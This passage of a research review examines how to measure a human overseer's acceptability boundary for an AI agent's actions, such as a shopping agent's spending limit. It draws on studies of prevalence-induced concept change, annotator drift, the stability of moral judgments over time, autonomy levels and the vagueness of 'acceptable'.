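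Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep a rough count of their own answers. Someone who notices that they rarely say "blue" any more may think they have become too strict and start saying it more readily. Feedback draws attention to mistakes instead. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people become more reluctant to say "blue".

A second experiment tested 48 people on shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people more reluctant to report the rare category. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who did that condition first. Those who had done the feedback condition first kept judging strictly, as they had learned to do from the feedback.

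Using feedback to keep the boundary from moving would teach an overseer the designer's boundary. When participants got feedback, they all ended up with similar curves, because the experimenters had decided where blue began. An overseer gets a different kind of feedback when an approved purchase turns out to be a waste of money, but nobody seems to know whether that would raise or lower the limit.

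### How general is the effect?

Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the dots and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older adults' judgments shifted less in both tasks. The researchers analysed the answers with a model by Robert Wilson, in which each judgment depends on the current case, recent cases and recent answers. Recent cases shift the next judgment in the opposite direction, so a borderline purchase looks worse after a run of trivial ones. Recent answers make people more likely to give the same answer again. Older adults repeated their answers more, which may partly explain why their judgments shifted less. If so, their steadier boundary does not necessarily reflect more careful thought.

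In Wilson's model, these influences act on every trial, whether or not the mix is changing. So even in a short session, a handful of similar purchases could affect the next answer.

Another explanation, range-frequency theory, holds that people judge a case by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and how it ranks among the others. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), cite a supporting study by Levari in which the shift shrank or disappeared when the rare category became more extreme as it became rarer. They also report exceptions. The effect appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's, for example, which suggests that learned social standards can override the mix of cases.

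Albrecht and Spektor then trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. The network favoured the common category, whereas people who get no feedback favour the rare one. A designer who tested a questioning method on simulated overseers like this would therefore see drift in the wrong direction.

The shift may also affect more than the rule people use to answer. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that when 90% of the colours came from one category, how similar the colours seemed to participants also changed, even though the task did not involve sorting them into categories. If purchases work the same way, asking people to hold their standard constant would not be enough, because the purchases themselves would look different to them.

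### What adaptive questions do to the mix

A staircase or QUEST soon presents only prices close to its current estimate, so the overseer sees a run of borderline cases. If people judge purchases against those they have recently seen, the method could move the boundary it is meant to find. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have tested whether an adaptive method by itself shifts a yes-or-no boundary. Levari and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used yes-or-no judgments, but on fixed schedules.

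As a simple model, suppose the overseer's working boundary lies 30% of the way from 64 dollars to the average price of recent purchases, with distance measured in doublings of price. The 30% is an invented figure.

| Method | Where the prices centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven fixed prices, equally often | $32 | Boundary of $52 instead of $64 |
| Staircase or QUEST aimed at 50% rejection | The boundary itself | $64, but with about twice as many judgments |
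| Adaptive method aimed at 5% rejection | Well below the boundary | $15 instead of $23 |

The fixed design gives a stable but wrong answer, and asking more questions doesn't correct it. Levari and colleagues' constant-mix groups may have had the same problem, since a boundary that doesn't move can still depend on the mix.

The ordinary adaptive method still reaches the correct price, because the questions and the working boundary agree only at 64 dollars, but it takes longer. If an early slip sends the questions up to 128 dollars, the working boundary follows them to 79 dollars. The questions are then only 0.7 doublings above the working boundary instead of a full doubling, so the answers do less to correct the mistake. If the boundary moves a share w of the way towards recent prices, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − w)². For w = 0.3, that raises the number from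 16 to 33.

A moving boundary affects cautious targets most. A method aimed at the price that the overseer rejects 5% of the time shows them almost nothing unacceptable, much like the late trials with 6% blue dots. The working boundary falls, the method lowers its prices to keep rejections at 5%, and the boundary falls further. This stops when prices reach about 15 dollars and the working boundary is at about 41 dollars. Lyu and colleagues' explanation also implies a falling boundary, since an overseer who notices that they approve everything may start looking for something to refuse. This is another reason to measure the 50% point and calculate a cautious limit from it.

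### Annotators who change partway through

Drift can also come from the person judging the cases. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for it in the records of 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs as cats, trucks, ships and so on. Average accuracy was about 95%. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred photographs and the second. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced about one such case. Other workers labelled the same photographs accurately, so harder pictures don't explain the drops.

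Nine of the 18 workers had passed the attention checks. One of them got nine of the ten checks right even though their accuracy temporarily fell to about 15% around the 110th photograph. The checks came about once every twenty photographs, so a lapse that short could contain just one. Another worker, who failed the checks, was nearly perfect for 120 photographs before their accuracy collapsed.

These are the extreme cases, less than 1% of the workers. The others may have drifted by smaller amounts, but the data give no reason to expect most people's accuracy to collapse within 30 judgments. The data also measure accuracy on a task with right answers, so they are better evidence about inattention than about standards. The fall in rejected commands among Anthropic's testers was probably due to inattention too. Mou and colleagues cite one result that may involve a change of standard. In a study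 of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. That drop alone can't show whether the radiologists' standard or their skill had changed.

Mou and colleagues' solution is an AI system that tracks the expert's recent accuracy and gives the expert fewer cases when it drops. In simulations based on three of the drifting workers, the system raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by about one to three percentage points. A designer can't copy this directly for spending limits, because there are no right answers to track. The nearest substitute is to check the overseer's answers against each other.

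### Safeguards and their cost

The designer could show the overseer the same anchor purchase at intervals. Lyu and colleagues suggest something similar for radiologists: employers could mix cases with a known diagnosis into the day's work, though they note that this adds to the caseload. An overseer should get no feedback on the anchors, which have to be near the boundary to reveal drift. If the limit fell from 64 to 32 dollars, the overseer would still reject almost every 1,024-dollar purchase and accept almost every 1-dollar one, but rejections at 64 dollars would rise from 50% to 88%.

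Even well-placed anchors need some repetition. The designer needs about eight judgments near the boundary early in the session and eight late in it to detect a shift of one doubling at two standard errors. Detecting a shift of half a doubling takes 64 judgments in all. These judgments also help to locate the boundary, and an adaptive run already contains many of them. Comparing the two halves of a run requires no extra judgments, but with 32 judgments near the boundary it can reveal only shifts of about 0.7 doublings or more.

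A variation is to repeat a set of early purchases at the end. An overseer with a fixed boundary would still change their answer about a 64-dollar purchase half the time, so the designer has to look at the direction of the changes. With ten such purchases and no drift, about five answers would change, equally often in each direction. If the boundary had fallen to 32 dollars, about four would change from acceptance to rejection and fewer than one the other way. The check takes ten judgments, and it fails if the overseer remembers the earlier answers and repeats them. Using a different product at the same price makes that less likely, but the product may then affect the answer.

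Alternating between two staircases, one starting from a low price and one from a high price, helps distinguish drift from a bad start. Leek and colleagues described an interleaved procedure for unstable curves in 1991. If both staircases settle at the same price and then move together, the boundary is probably moving. If they stay far apart, at least one hasn't reached the boundary yet. The second staircase needs perhaps four extra judgments to reach the boundary, and it can't reveal a shift caused by the mix of cases, because the overseer sees both staircases as a single series of purchases.

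The designer can control the mix by adding clear cases at a constant rate. Adding two for every three borderline purchases would raise a search from 16 judgments to 27. The added cases can also serve as catch trials, so a designer who already checks for careless answers would need few extra judgments. Choosing the mix is harder. An even split between acceptable and unacceptable purchases is convenient, but a competent shopping agent will rarely propose anything outrageous. If the effect carries over from ethics boards to shopping, the overseer will therefore be stricter in daily use than in a session with so many bad purchases.

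Matching the mix of purchases the overseer sees in daily use would take many more judgments. Suppose the overseer would object to one in twenty of the purchases an agent proposes in daily use. A search with 16 judgments near the boundary produces about eight rejections, so the designer would have to add 144 purchases that the overseer is sure to accept. Long before the end of such a session, inattention would probably be a bigger problem than the shift the added purchases were meant to prevent.

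## Do people give the same moral answer on another day?

A boundary that stays the same throughout a session may be different a week later. Testing this requires asking the same people about the same cases on different days, which nobody seems to have done with judgments of what an AI agent may do. The best evidence comes from people choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, so it bears on AI conduct only by analogy. As before, figures without a named source are calculations, most of them for the purchasing example.

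### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

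In one hard pair in Study Two, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. The researchers measured each person's stability as the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Average stability was 86% to 88% for the three hard pairs in Study Two and 99% or slightly more for the three easy pairs, on which almost everybody agreed. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

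These scores slightly overstate how consistent people are. Someone who answered by coin toss all 20 times would score about 59%, because one patient would be chosen more often by chance.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers vary. In Study Two, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, even on the hard pairs. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one. On the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

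*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger study by many of the same researchers. The 1,410 participants were asked to complete up to five sessions about two days apart. They saw eight facts about each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Each session again had 60 comparisons, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. People who drop out of a study like this are probably less careful than those who stay, so the full group's answers may have been less stable.

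Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then had the models predict 10,000 random comparisons and scored how far each person's models agreed beyond chance. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. They also split people at the median on both kinds of stability, which gave four groups.

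| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of separate sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but relied on more facts at the start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many facts in use throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Largest shifts in the weight given to each fact |

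The researchers trained AI models to predict people's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The 5-point gap came from a language model trained on everybody's answers together, which predicted every group less accurately than models trained for individual people. For people unstable on both measures, the predictions of a model trained on one session tended to become less accurate as more questions went by.

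### Dilemmas a week apart

Participants in the kidney studies had to choose one patient, so they never said whether anything was acceptable. Someone who became stricter about everything could keep making the same choices, and the studies would not detect the change, even though it would move an acceptability boundary.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked a question closer to one an overseer would ask. They gave 288 participants six dilemmas in which a person could sacrifice one life to save five, and had them rate on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, in effect switching between yes and no. The share that crossed ranged from 8%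 to 20% across the dilemmas.

This 14% counts disagreements between two answers, while the similar-looking kidney figures count departures from a person's usual answer. The spread of scores that Boerstler and colleagues report implies that two answers by the same person to a hard pair differed roughly 15% to 19% of the time, which is towards the top of the range for the dilemmas.

People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas are strange. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared these answers with responses to two questionnaires about general moral principles and found similar stability on three measures.

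### Repeated judgments of AI responses

In two recent papers, people judged the same AI responses more than once, but they said how much they liked a response, not whether the system was allowed to give it. In one of them, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the clear preferences to test AI models. A designer looking for a boundary can't leave out the close calls, because they show where the boundary lies. Boerstler and colleagues likewise note that in judgments about who should get a kidney, the most informative answers are also the least stable.

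*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether people's ratings reflect real opinions. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models to produce answers that people rate highly. In a public collection of such ratings, the researchers found 44 cases where one person had scored the identical AI response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", ratings from people with no real opinion to report. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 14 cases as preferences that people put together on the spot from whatever came to mind.

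These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the search picked out only inconsistent ratings. But non-attitudes would be a serious problem for measuring boundaries. An overseer who has never thought about whether an agent may book refundable hotels might accept a booking today and reject the same one tomorrow, because they have no boundary for the designer to find.

### What a fixed boundary already predicts

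A person with a fixed psychometric function still changes answers from day to day, mostly on hard cases, so changed answers in the kidney studies don't by themselves show that people's values moved. The overseer with a 64-dollar limit rejects a 128-dollar purchase 88% of the time, which is about how consistent people were on the hard kidney pairs. The same overseer would reject a 315-dollar purchase 99% of the time, which is about how consistent people were on the easy pairs. The main figures from Study Two are therefore what we would expect if nobody's values moved, provided that the hard pairs lay fairly close to people's boundaries and the easy ones far away.

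There is good evidence that people's answers are less stable when they see the two options as close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. Among the hard pairs, answers were more stable when the patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The number of facts that differed explained little. One easy pair differed on all five facts, as the hard pairs did, but answers to it were still 99% stable. Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were less stable on pairs that the person judging them saw as close.

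The fitted models give weaker evidence of change than they appear to. In the smaller study, models of one person's separate sessions gave the same answer on about 80% of all possible comparisons. As a benchmark, Boerstler and colleagues simulated someone who applied a fixed list of rules without error, and the models of that person's sessions gave the same answer 88% of the time. They took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But real people waver on close calls even when their priorities stay the same, and that would also lower the agreement. A fairer benchmark would include this wavering in the simulation.

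Prediction error is higher for unstable people for a similar reason. If somebody answers a question one way 60% of the time and the other way 40%, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 40% of the time.

### Patterns that would show a real change

To separate noise from a change of mind, a researcher needs to know when answers change and in which direction. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a way to do this for choices between gambles. The researcher asks each question twice in every session, well apart, and assumes that a reversal within one short session is error but that true preferences may differ between sessions. If answers reverse more often between sessions than within them, error alone can't explain the reversals.

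*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows how to separate random error from changes in true preference. If each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers in the same session disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 18% disagreement means an error rate of 10%. If disagreement between sessions is 30%, error still accounts for 18 points, and the true preference must have differed in about 19% of the pairs of sessions to produce the other 12.

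In Birnbaum's own experiment, 22 people answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Of these, 21 tended to reverse their answers more often as the gap between sessions grew, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences changed. This is much stronger evidence than the kidney studies offer, but it concerns gambles for small sums of money. An overseer's limits could be more or less stable than those preferences.

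The table shows what each kind of movement would do to answers about a purchase somewhat above or below the boundary.

| The boundary | Reversals between sessions, compared with within one | As the gap between sessions grows | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Equally common | No change | Both ways equally |
| Varies with each day's mood | More common | No further change | Both ways equally |
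| Wanders slowly | More common | Keep rising | Either way |
| Moves once and stays there | More common if the sessions fall on either side of the move | Rise, since a longer gap is likelier to include the move | One way |

A change in which facts count is a further sign, since a fixed rule for weighing them would not produce one.

Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between sessions fell with time, which a fixed boundary doesn't predict. But the effect was small, and practice at the task could explain it as well as a change in values could. Both kidney studies had the design that Birnbaum and Wan recommend, at least from Study Two on, so the data for a better test may already exist. However, neither paper reports reversals within a session separately from those between sessions, or whether the changed answers mostly went one way.

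Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong came closest to testing for one-way shifts by asking 241 of their participants a third time. If people had changed their minds for a reason, their new answers should have lasted. But people who had crossed the midpoint between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as people who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals. The simplest reading is that people who switched were often close to their boundary and kept wavering. But people don't always know why they changed an answer, so reasons may have played a larger role than the self-reports suggest.

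The clearest sign that people changed which facts they counted is that those with stable answers came to rely on fewer of them. Keswani and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the weights, which is zero for someone who uses a single fact and about 2.1 for someone who uses all eight equally. It fell across sessions in both groups with stable answers. But a model fitted to only 60 answers gives some weight to irrelevant facts by chance, and less so when the answers are more consistent. Practice could therefore lower the entropy by making people more consistent, without changing their priorities.

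The large shifts among the doubly unstable people are harder to interpret. The measure of these shifts adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow, even if the fitted weights only jump around at random. Its strong correlation with session number (0.74) is therefore poor evidence that people's priorities were moving steadily. Some people probably did change how they decided, but most of the changed answers could have come from people wavering on choices they found close.

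### Which answer should count?

Suppose the overseer's limit was 64 dollars on one Monday and 32 dollars on the next, with enough judgments on both days to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. The agent still needs a rule for when to ask before buying.

Keswani and colleagues hold that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from more experience and reflection, and ignore those from tiredness or wandering attention. If the overseer lowered the limit after working out how quickly small purchases add up, the later figure deserves priority. If they were in a bad mood on the second Monday, neither figure does, since they may have been in an unusually good mood on the first.

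This rule is hard to apply. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of their values. But making choices may instead have helped them work out what mattered to them, and then their later answers would be better evidence. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't settle this, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Even reasons may not be enough, because people in the study with stable answers tended to report that more facts mattered than their choices reflected, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance.

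Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are more sceptical. They argue that two incompatible moral judgments of the same act can't both be correct, so without an independent way to tell which is right, we have no good reason to trust either. This is a serious objection to using one survey to decide who gets a kidney, but it seems much weaker for household spending. They point out that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. A spending limit is also at least partly a matter of taste. The objection would be serious again if the question were whether an agent may mislead a seller to get a lower price.

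If mood raises a person's limit on some days and lowers it on others, an average over several days will be closer to their usual limit than any one day's answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a similar effect across cases, since a person's overall pattern of answers tends to be steadier than their answer to any one dilemma. But averaging works badly after a real change of mind. The average of 64 and 32 dollars on the doubling scale is about 45 dollars, which was not the overseer's limit on either Monday.

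Averaging also fails if the disturbance always shifts answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about paid raters under lasting strain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They offer a hypothesis and no new data, but the logic is sound. An overseer who always answers at the end of a long working day may be too strict, or too lax, in every session.

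**Asking people to reconsider.** The designer could instead show the overseer both answers and ask which one should stand. Unlike averaging, this lets the overseer explain a real change. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who may want to weigh each case carefully. Just asking "are you sure?" is unlikely to be enough. In Study Two, people gave a different answer from their usual one on hard pairs about one time in eight, but they almost never went back at the confirmation window. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong propose giving people arguments against their earlier judgment to test whether reflection changes it. That would prompt more thought, but whoever chose the arguments could steer the result.

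Asking an overseer to reconsider makes most sense when their whole boundary has moved. An overseer with a fixed limit still wavers over purchases close to it, and asking them to settle each one would force them to take a firm view where they have none. Boerstler and colleagues note that such a person may be indifferent. That is harmless in a choice between two brands of coffee, but in a kidney case the outcome matters to the patients. For purchases, the agent can also leave the limit unsettled for a while and ask about anything between 32 and 64 dollars.

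### What a second session adds

More questions on the same day reduce the error from wavering answers, but they can't show whether the day was typical. Suppose the overseer's boundary varies from day to day around a long-run value, with a standard deviation of τ doublings. If the designer asks n questions in total, all near the boundary and spread evenly over k sessions, then

standard error = √(τ²/k + 4s²/n)

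The first term shrinks only with more sessions, while the second is the usual error from n judgments. The table uses a spread of 0.5 and two invented values of τ, since no study has measured τ for an overseer.

| Sessions | Judgments in total | Standard error if τ = 0.1 | Standard error if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
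| 4 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

If the boundary hardly varies between days, a second session is little better than asking the same number of extra questions in the first. If it varies by half a doubling, two sessions of 16 judgments locate it more precisely than any number of judgments in one session. In that case, the designer who asked 100 questions in a single day would understate the error by reporting a standard error of a tenth of a doubling.

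A designer can't know in advance which case applies, but a second session helps to find out. As with the two halves of a single session, a designer who collects 16 judgments near the boundary on each day can detect a shift of about 0.7 doublings or more, such as a drop from 64 to 39 dollars. Comparing the two boundaries takes far fewer judgments than counting reversals on individual purchases. If τ is 0.5, reversals at 128 dollars would rise only from about 23% within a day to 26% between days, and detecting that difference would take well over a thousand pairs of answers.

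The gap between sessions should be long enough for the overseer to forget individual answers and for a passing mood to lift. The moral studies used gaps of one day to about a week. Two sessions aren't enough to tell an odd day from a lasting change, because either would produce two different limits. A third can help. If the limit was 64 dollars, then 32, and then 32 again, the overseer has probably changed their mind, whereas a return to 64 suggests that the second day was the odd one. Three sessions of 16 judgments each require 48 judgments and perhaps two weeks of waiting.

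## Is there one boundary on one scale to be found?

The search for the 64-dollar limit relied on three assumptions: the designer could rank purchases by price, the overseer would object more as the price rose, and nothing else about the purchases changed. These assumptions fit prices well, but they fit many other things AI systems do less well. As before, figures without a named source are calculations, most of them for the purchasing example.

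### Levels without equal steps

Designers often want to know how much an AI system may do by itself, but autonomy has no natural unit like the dollar. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then sorted the written answers into five levels, using fixed rules and a majority vote. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models.

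| Level | What the AI does | The same level for a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The overseer shops alone |
| 2 | Suggests | It recommends a product |
| 3 | Does the work, which takes effect only after approval | It fills the basket and waits |
| 4 | Decides and acts unless the person stops it | It pays unless the overseer cancels |
| 5 | Decides and acts alone | It pays |

The researchers coded 1,535 answers about particular tasks, each at the highest level the developer would accept. The median was level 3, and 26% of the answers were higher. For design work and for tasks such as mentoring, the median was level 2, so the highest level a developer would accept depends on the task.

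Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish two boundaries on this scale. At the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, the AI goes from giving advice to producing the work. At the decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4, the developer's approval becomes optional. The table gives the odds ratio for crossing each boundary when a factor rises by one standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means developers were less likely to cross, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

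| Factor | Action boundary | Decision-making boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling accountable for the task | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Identifying with the task | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Finding the task demanding | 0.97 | 1.20* |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 | 1.29* |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 | 1.46* |

The researchers conclude that accountability predicts whether developers let AI produce the work, while identity and task demands predict whether they let it decide. The evidence for such a clean split is weak. The odds ratios for accountability at the two boundaries are 0.82 and 0.91, which would lower a 50% chance of crossing to 45% and 48%. These estimates are too uncertain to show that accountability matters more at one boundary than the other, and the same is true of identity. The difference between the boundaries is clearest for task demands.

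Some of the earlier arithmetic no longer works when the designer has levels instead of prices. Nobody knows whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, so it is meaningless to place a boundary at "level 3.4", report a standard error of a quarter of a level, or average the reversals of a staircase. Binary search still works, because it only requires the levels to be in order. With five levels, it would find a perfectly consistent overseer's ceiling in at most three judgments. If the overseer is inconsistent, the designer can repeat the questions and report a rejection rate at each level.

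For their overall analysis, Choudhuri and colleagues used ordinal models, which don't assume that the steps are equal. As a check, they also ran a model that assumes equal steps, and the same factors predicted how much autonomy developers accepted. So an order seems to be enough to tell who accepts more autonomy, though not how much more.

Even the order of the levels may not hold for everyone. Coding each answer by its ceiling assumes that a developer who accepts level 5 would also accept level 3. But an overworked developer might prefer full automation to approving every piece of work. The result for demanding tasks is consistent with this, and the researchers suggest that the burden of checking can outweigh the value of keeping control. A search that stops at the first rejected level would miss this preference.

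### Too little and too much

On some scales, people object to both ends. An overseer may think a shopping agent careless if it warns about doubtful sellers once a year, and unbearable if it does so ten times a day. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes earlier research on timing alerts by weighing the urgency of the message and the harm of delay against the harm of breaking the person's concentration.

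Recent studies found complaints about both too little and too much unprompted help. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), an AI tutor stayed silent after 96% of its analyses of learners' work and sent about four unprompted messages per learner. Twelve people wished for more, and 11 of them had already received some. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a game assistant offered advice after every move, and four of the ten players complained about the interruptions. Several of them liked the same kind of help when they asked for it. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reports an acceptability score of 5.61 out of 7 for an assistant that waited until people had scrolled past about 20 items. Two people in an earlier round had compared a more proactive version to someone looking over their shoulder.

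These results don't fit on a single frequency scale, because the tutor responded to mistakes and the game assistant responded to every move. People may care more about what triggers a message than about how many they get. Still, neither fewer nor more messages is always better.

In the earlier simulations, threshold methods that assumed performance moves in only one direction failed badly when it rose and then fell. If the overseer wants between 2 and 16 warnings a week, the designer could instead start from a frequency the overseer accepts and search outwards for each edge, which takes about twice as many judgments. If the edges are close together, there may be no frequency that the overseer accepts even half the time. With a spread of 0.5 doublings at each edge and independent doubts about the two edges, this happens when they are less than about 0.9 doublings apart, such as 4 and 7 warnings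 a week.

A simpler approach would be to change the question so that the overseer can answer "too few", "about right" or "too many". The share of "too many" answers should then rise steadily with frequency and the share of "too few" answers should fall, so each share would have an ordinary threshold.

### What else people weigh

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 people about 100 ways to use or treat AI. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 items and ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each item was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide about launching nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

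The researchers predicted the average rating of each item from the share of people who had ticked each quality, using a model fitted to the other 99 items. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. With risk and benefit alone, the figure fell to 69.6%.

Ordering these items by risk would therefore put many of them in the wrong place. For example, 79% of people thought it risky to rely on AI to manage personal finances, while only 19% thought it risky to use AI to make a dating profile more attractive. Yet managing finances was rated more acceptable (4.25, compared with 3.23 for the dating profile), probably because only 1% considered it dishonest, compared with 84% for the profile.

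The 91.4% may be too high, since people who dislike an application may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues ran a strict check that gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation. Averages also leave out a lot of disagreement. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual judgments, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not predict one overseer's judgment well.

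The designer also can't simply merge the five qualities into one score and use that as the scale. Benefit was the strongest predictor for personal uses of AI but had no clear effect for uses by organizations, where reduced accountability mattered more.

Price alone can mislead in the same way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Of the 34 who had to decide on every action, 35% approved $12 travel insurance they had not asked for, and 32% approved a $25 lounge pass. The same people approved 94% of the actions their task required, including a $35 ride to the airport. Whether a purchase was part of the task seems to have mattered much more than its price.

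Warnings have the same problem. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites research in which people's openness to a notification depended on its content, who sent it, what they were doing and how they had dealt with earlier notifications.

A limit of 64 dollars therefore applies only to the kind of purchase the designer asked about. If the agent got a discount by lying to the seller, and the lie cut the odds of acceptance at every price to an eighth of what they were, the boundary would be 31 dollars. The designer can measure a boundary for each kind of purchase or estimate how much each feature matters, which needs a different kind of calculation.

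### No last acceptable cent

Even if only price mattered, there might be no exact point to find, because "acceptable" seems to be a vague word, like "tall" or "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the ancient puzzle that such words create. In the case of spending, the agent may spend 1 dollar, and if it may spend some amount, it may surely spend one cent more. Repeating that step 102,300 times leads to the conclusion that it may spend 1,024 dollars.

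The paradox needs cases ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, with tiny steps between them and a clear case at each end. A good scale for a staircase meets the same conditions, so we can't avoid the paradox by choosing a better scale.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Epistemicists think there is a last acceptable cent, but nobody can know which one it is. Most other theorists think the meaning of "acceptable" leaves some cases open, so there may be no fact about whether a 70-dollar purchase is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Graff Fara's view that the boundary is sharp but moves with the speaker's interests, so the speaker never finds it.

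The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed a statistical answer in 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Borel considered questions about whether something is a heap "badly put" if they require a yes or no answer. He replaced the sudden step with a smooth curve, much like the psychometric function. On the overseer's curve, going from 64 dollars to 64 dollars and one cent raises the chance of rejection by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Just reducing the random error to the size of that difference would take about 40 million answers at each price. If there is a last acceptable cent, it could not be detected from the answers, and the agent does not need to find it.

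*Vague judgment* (2017) develops Borel's idea for words such as "expensive". On this account, a person has a noisy impression of a quantity and compares it with a subjective criterion. This is close to the standard model of a sensory threshold, but it fits purchases less well because the overseer can read the exact price. The noise would have to come from how large the sum feels or from the criterion.

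The 50% point is useful for predicting answers whichever philosophical view is right, but it is less useful for deciding what the agent should do with a borderline purchase. Barberousse and Egré (2014), in *Borel on the Heap*, call the link between Borel's model and the idea of indeterminate meaning problematic, and the same difficulty arises here. An overseer who applies a definite limit unreliably could produce exactly the same curve as one who has no definite limit. Careful thought might help the first overseer find the limit, but for the second, the designer has to pick a cut-off for some other reason.

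How much each mistake bothers the overseer can supply that reason. If an unwanted purchase bothers the overseer ten times as much as a question from the agent, the agent should buy without asking only when the chance of rejection is below 10%. That lowers the limit for buying without asking from 64 dollars to about 30.

### Boundaries that the questions create

The 50% point is more doubtful as a boundary if the overseer had no attitude to measure before the questions began. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase.

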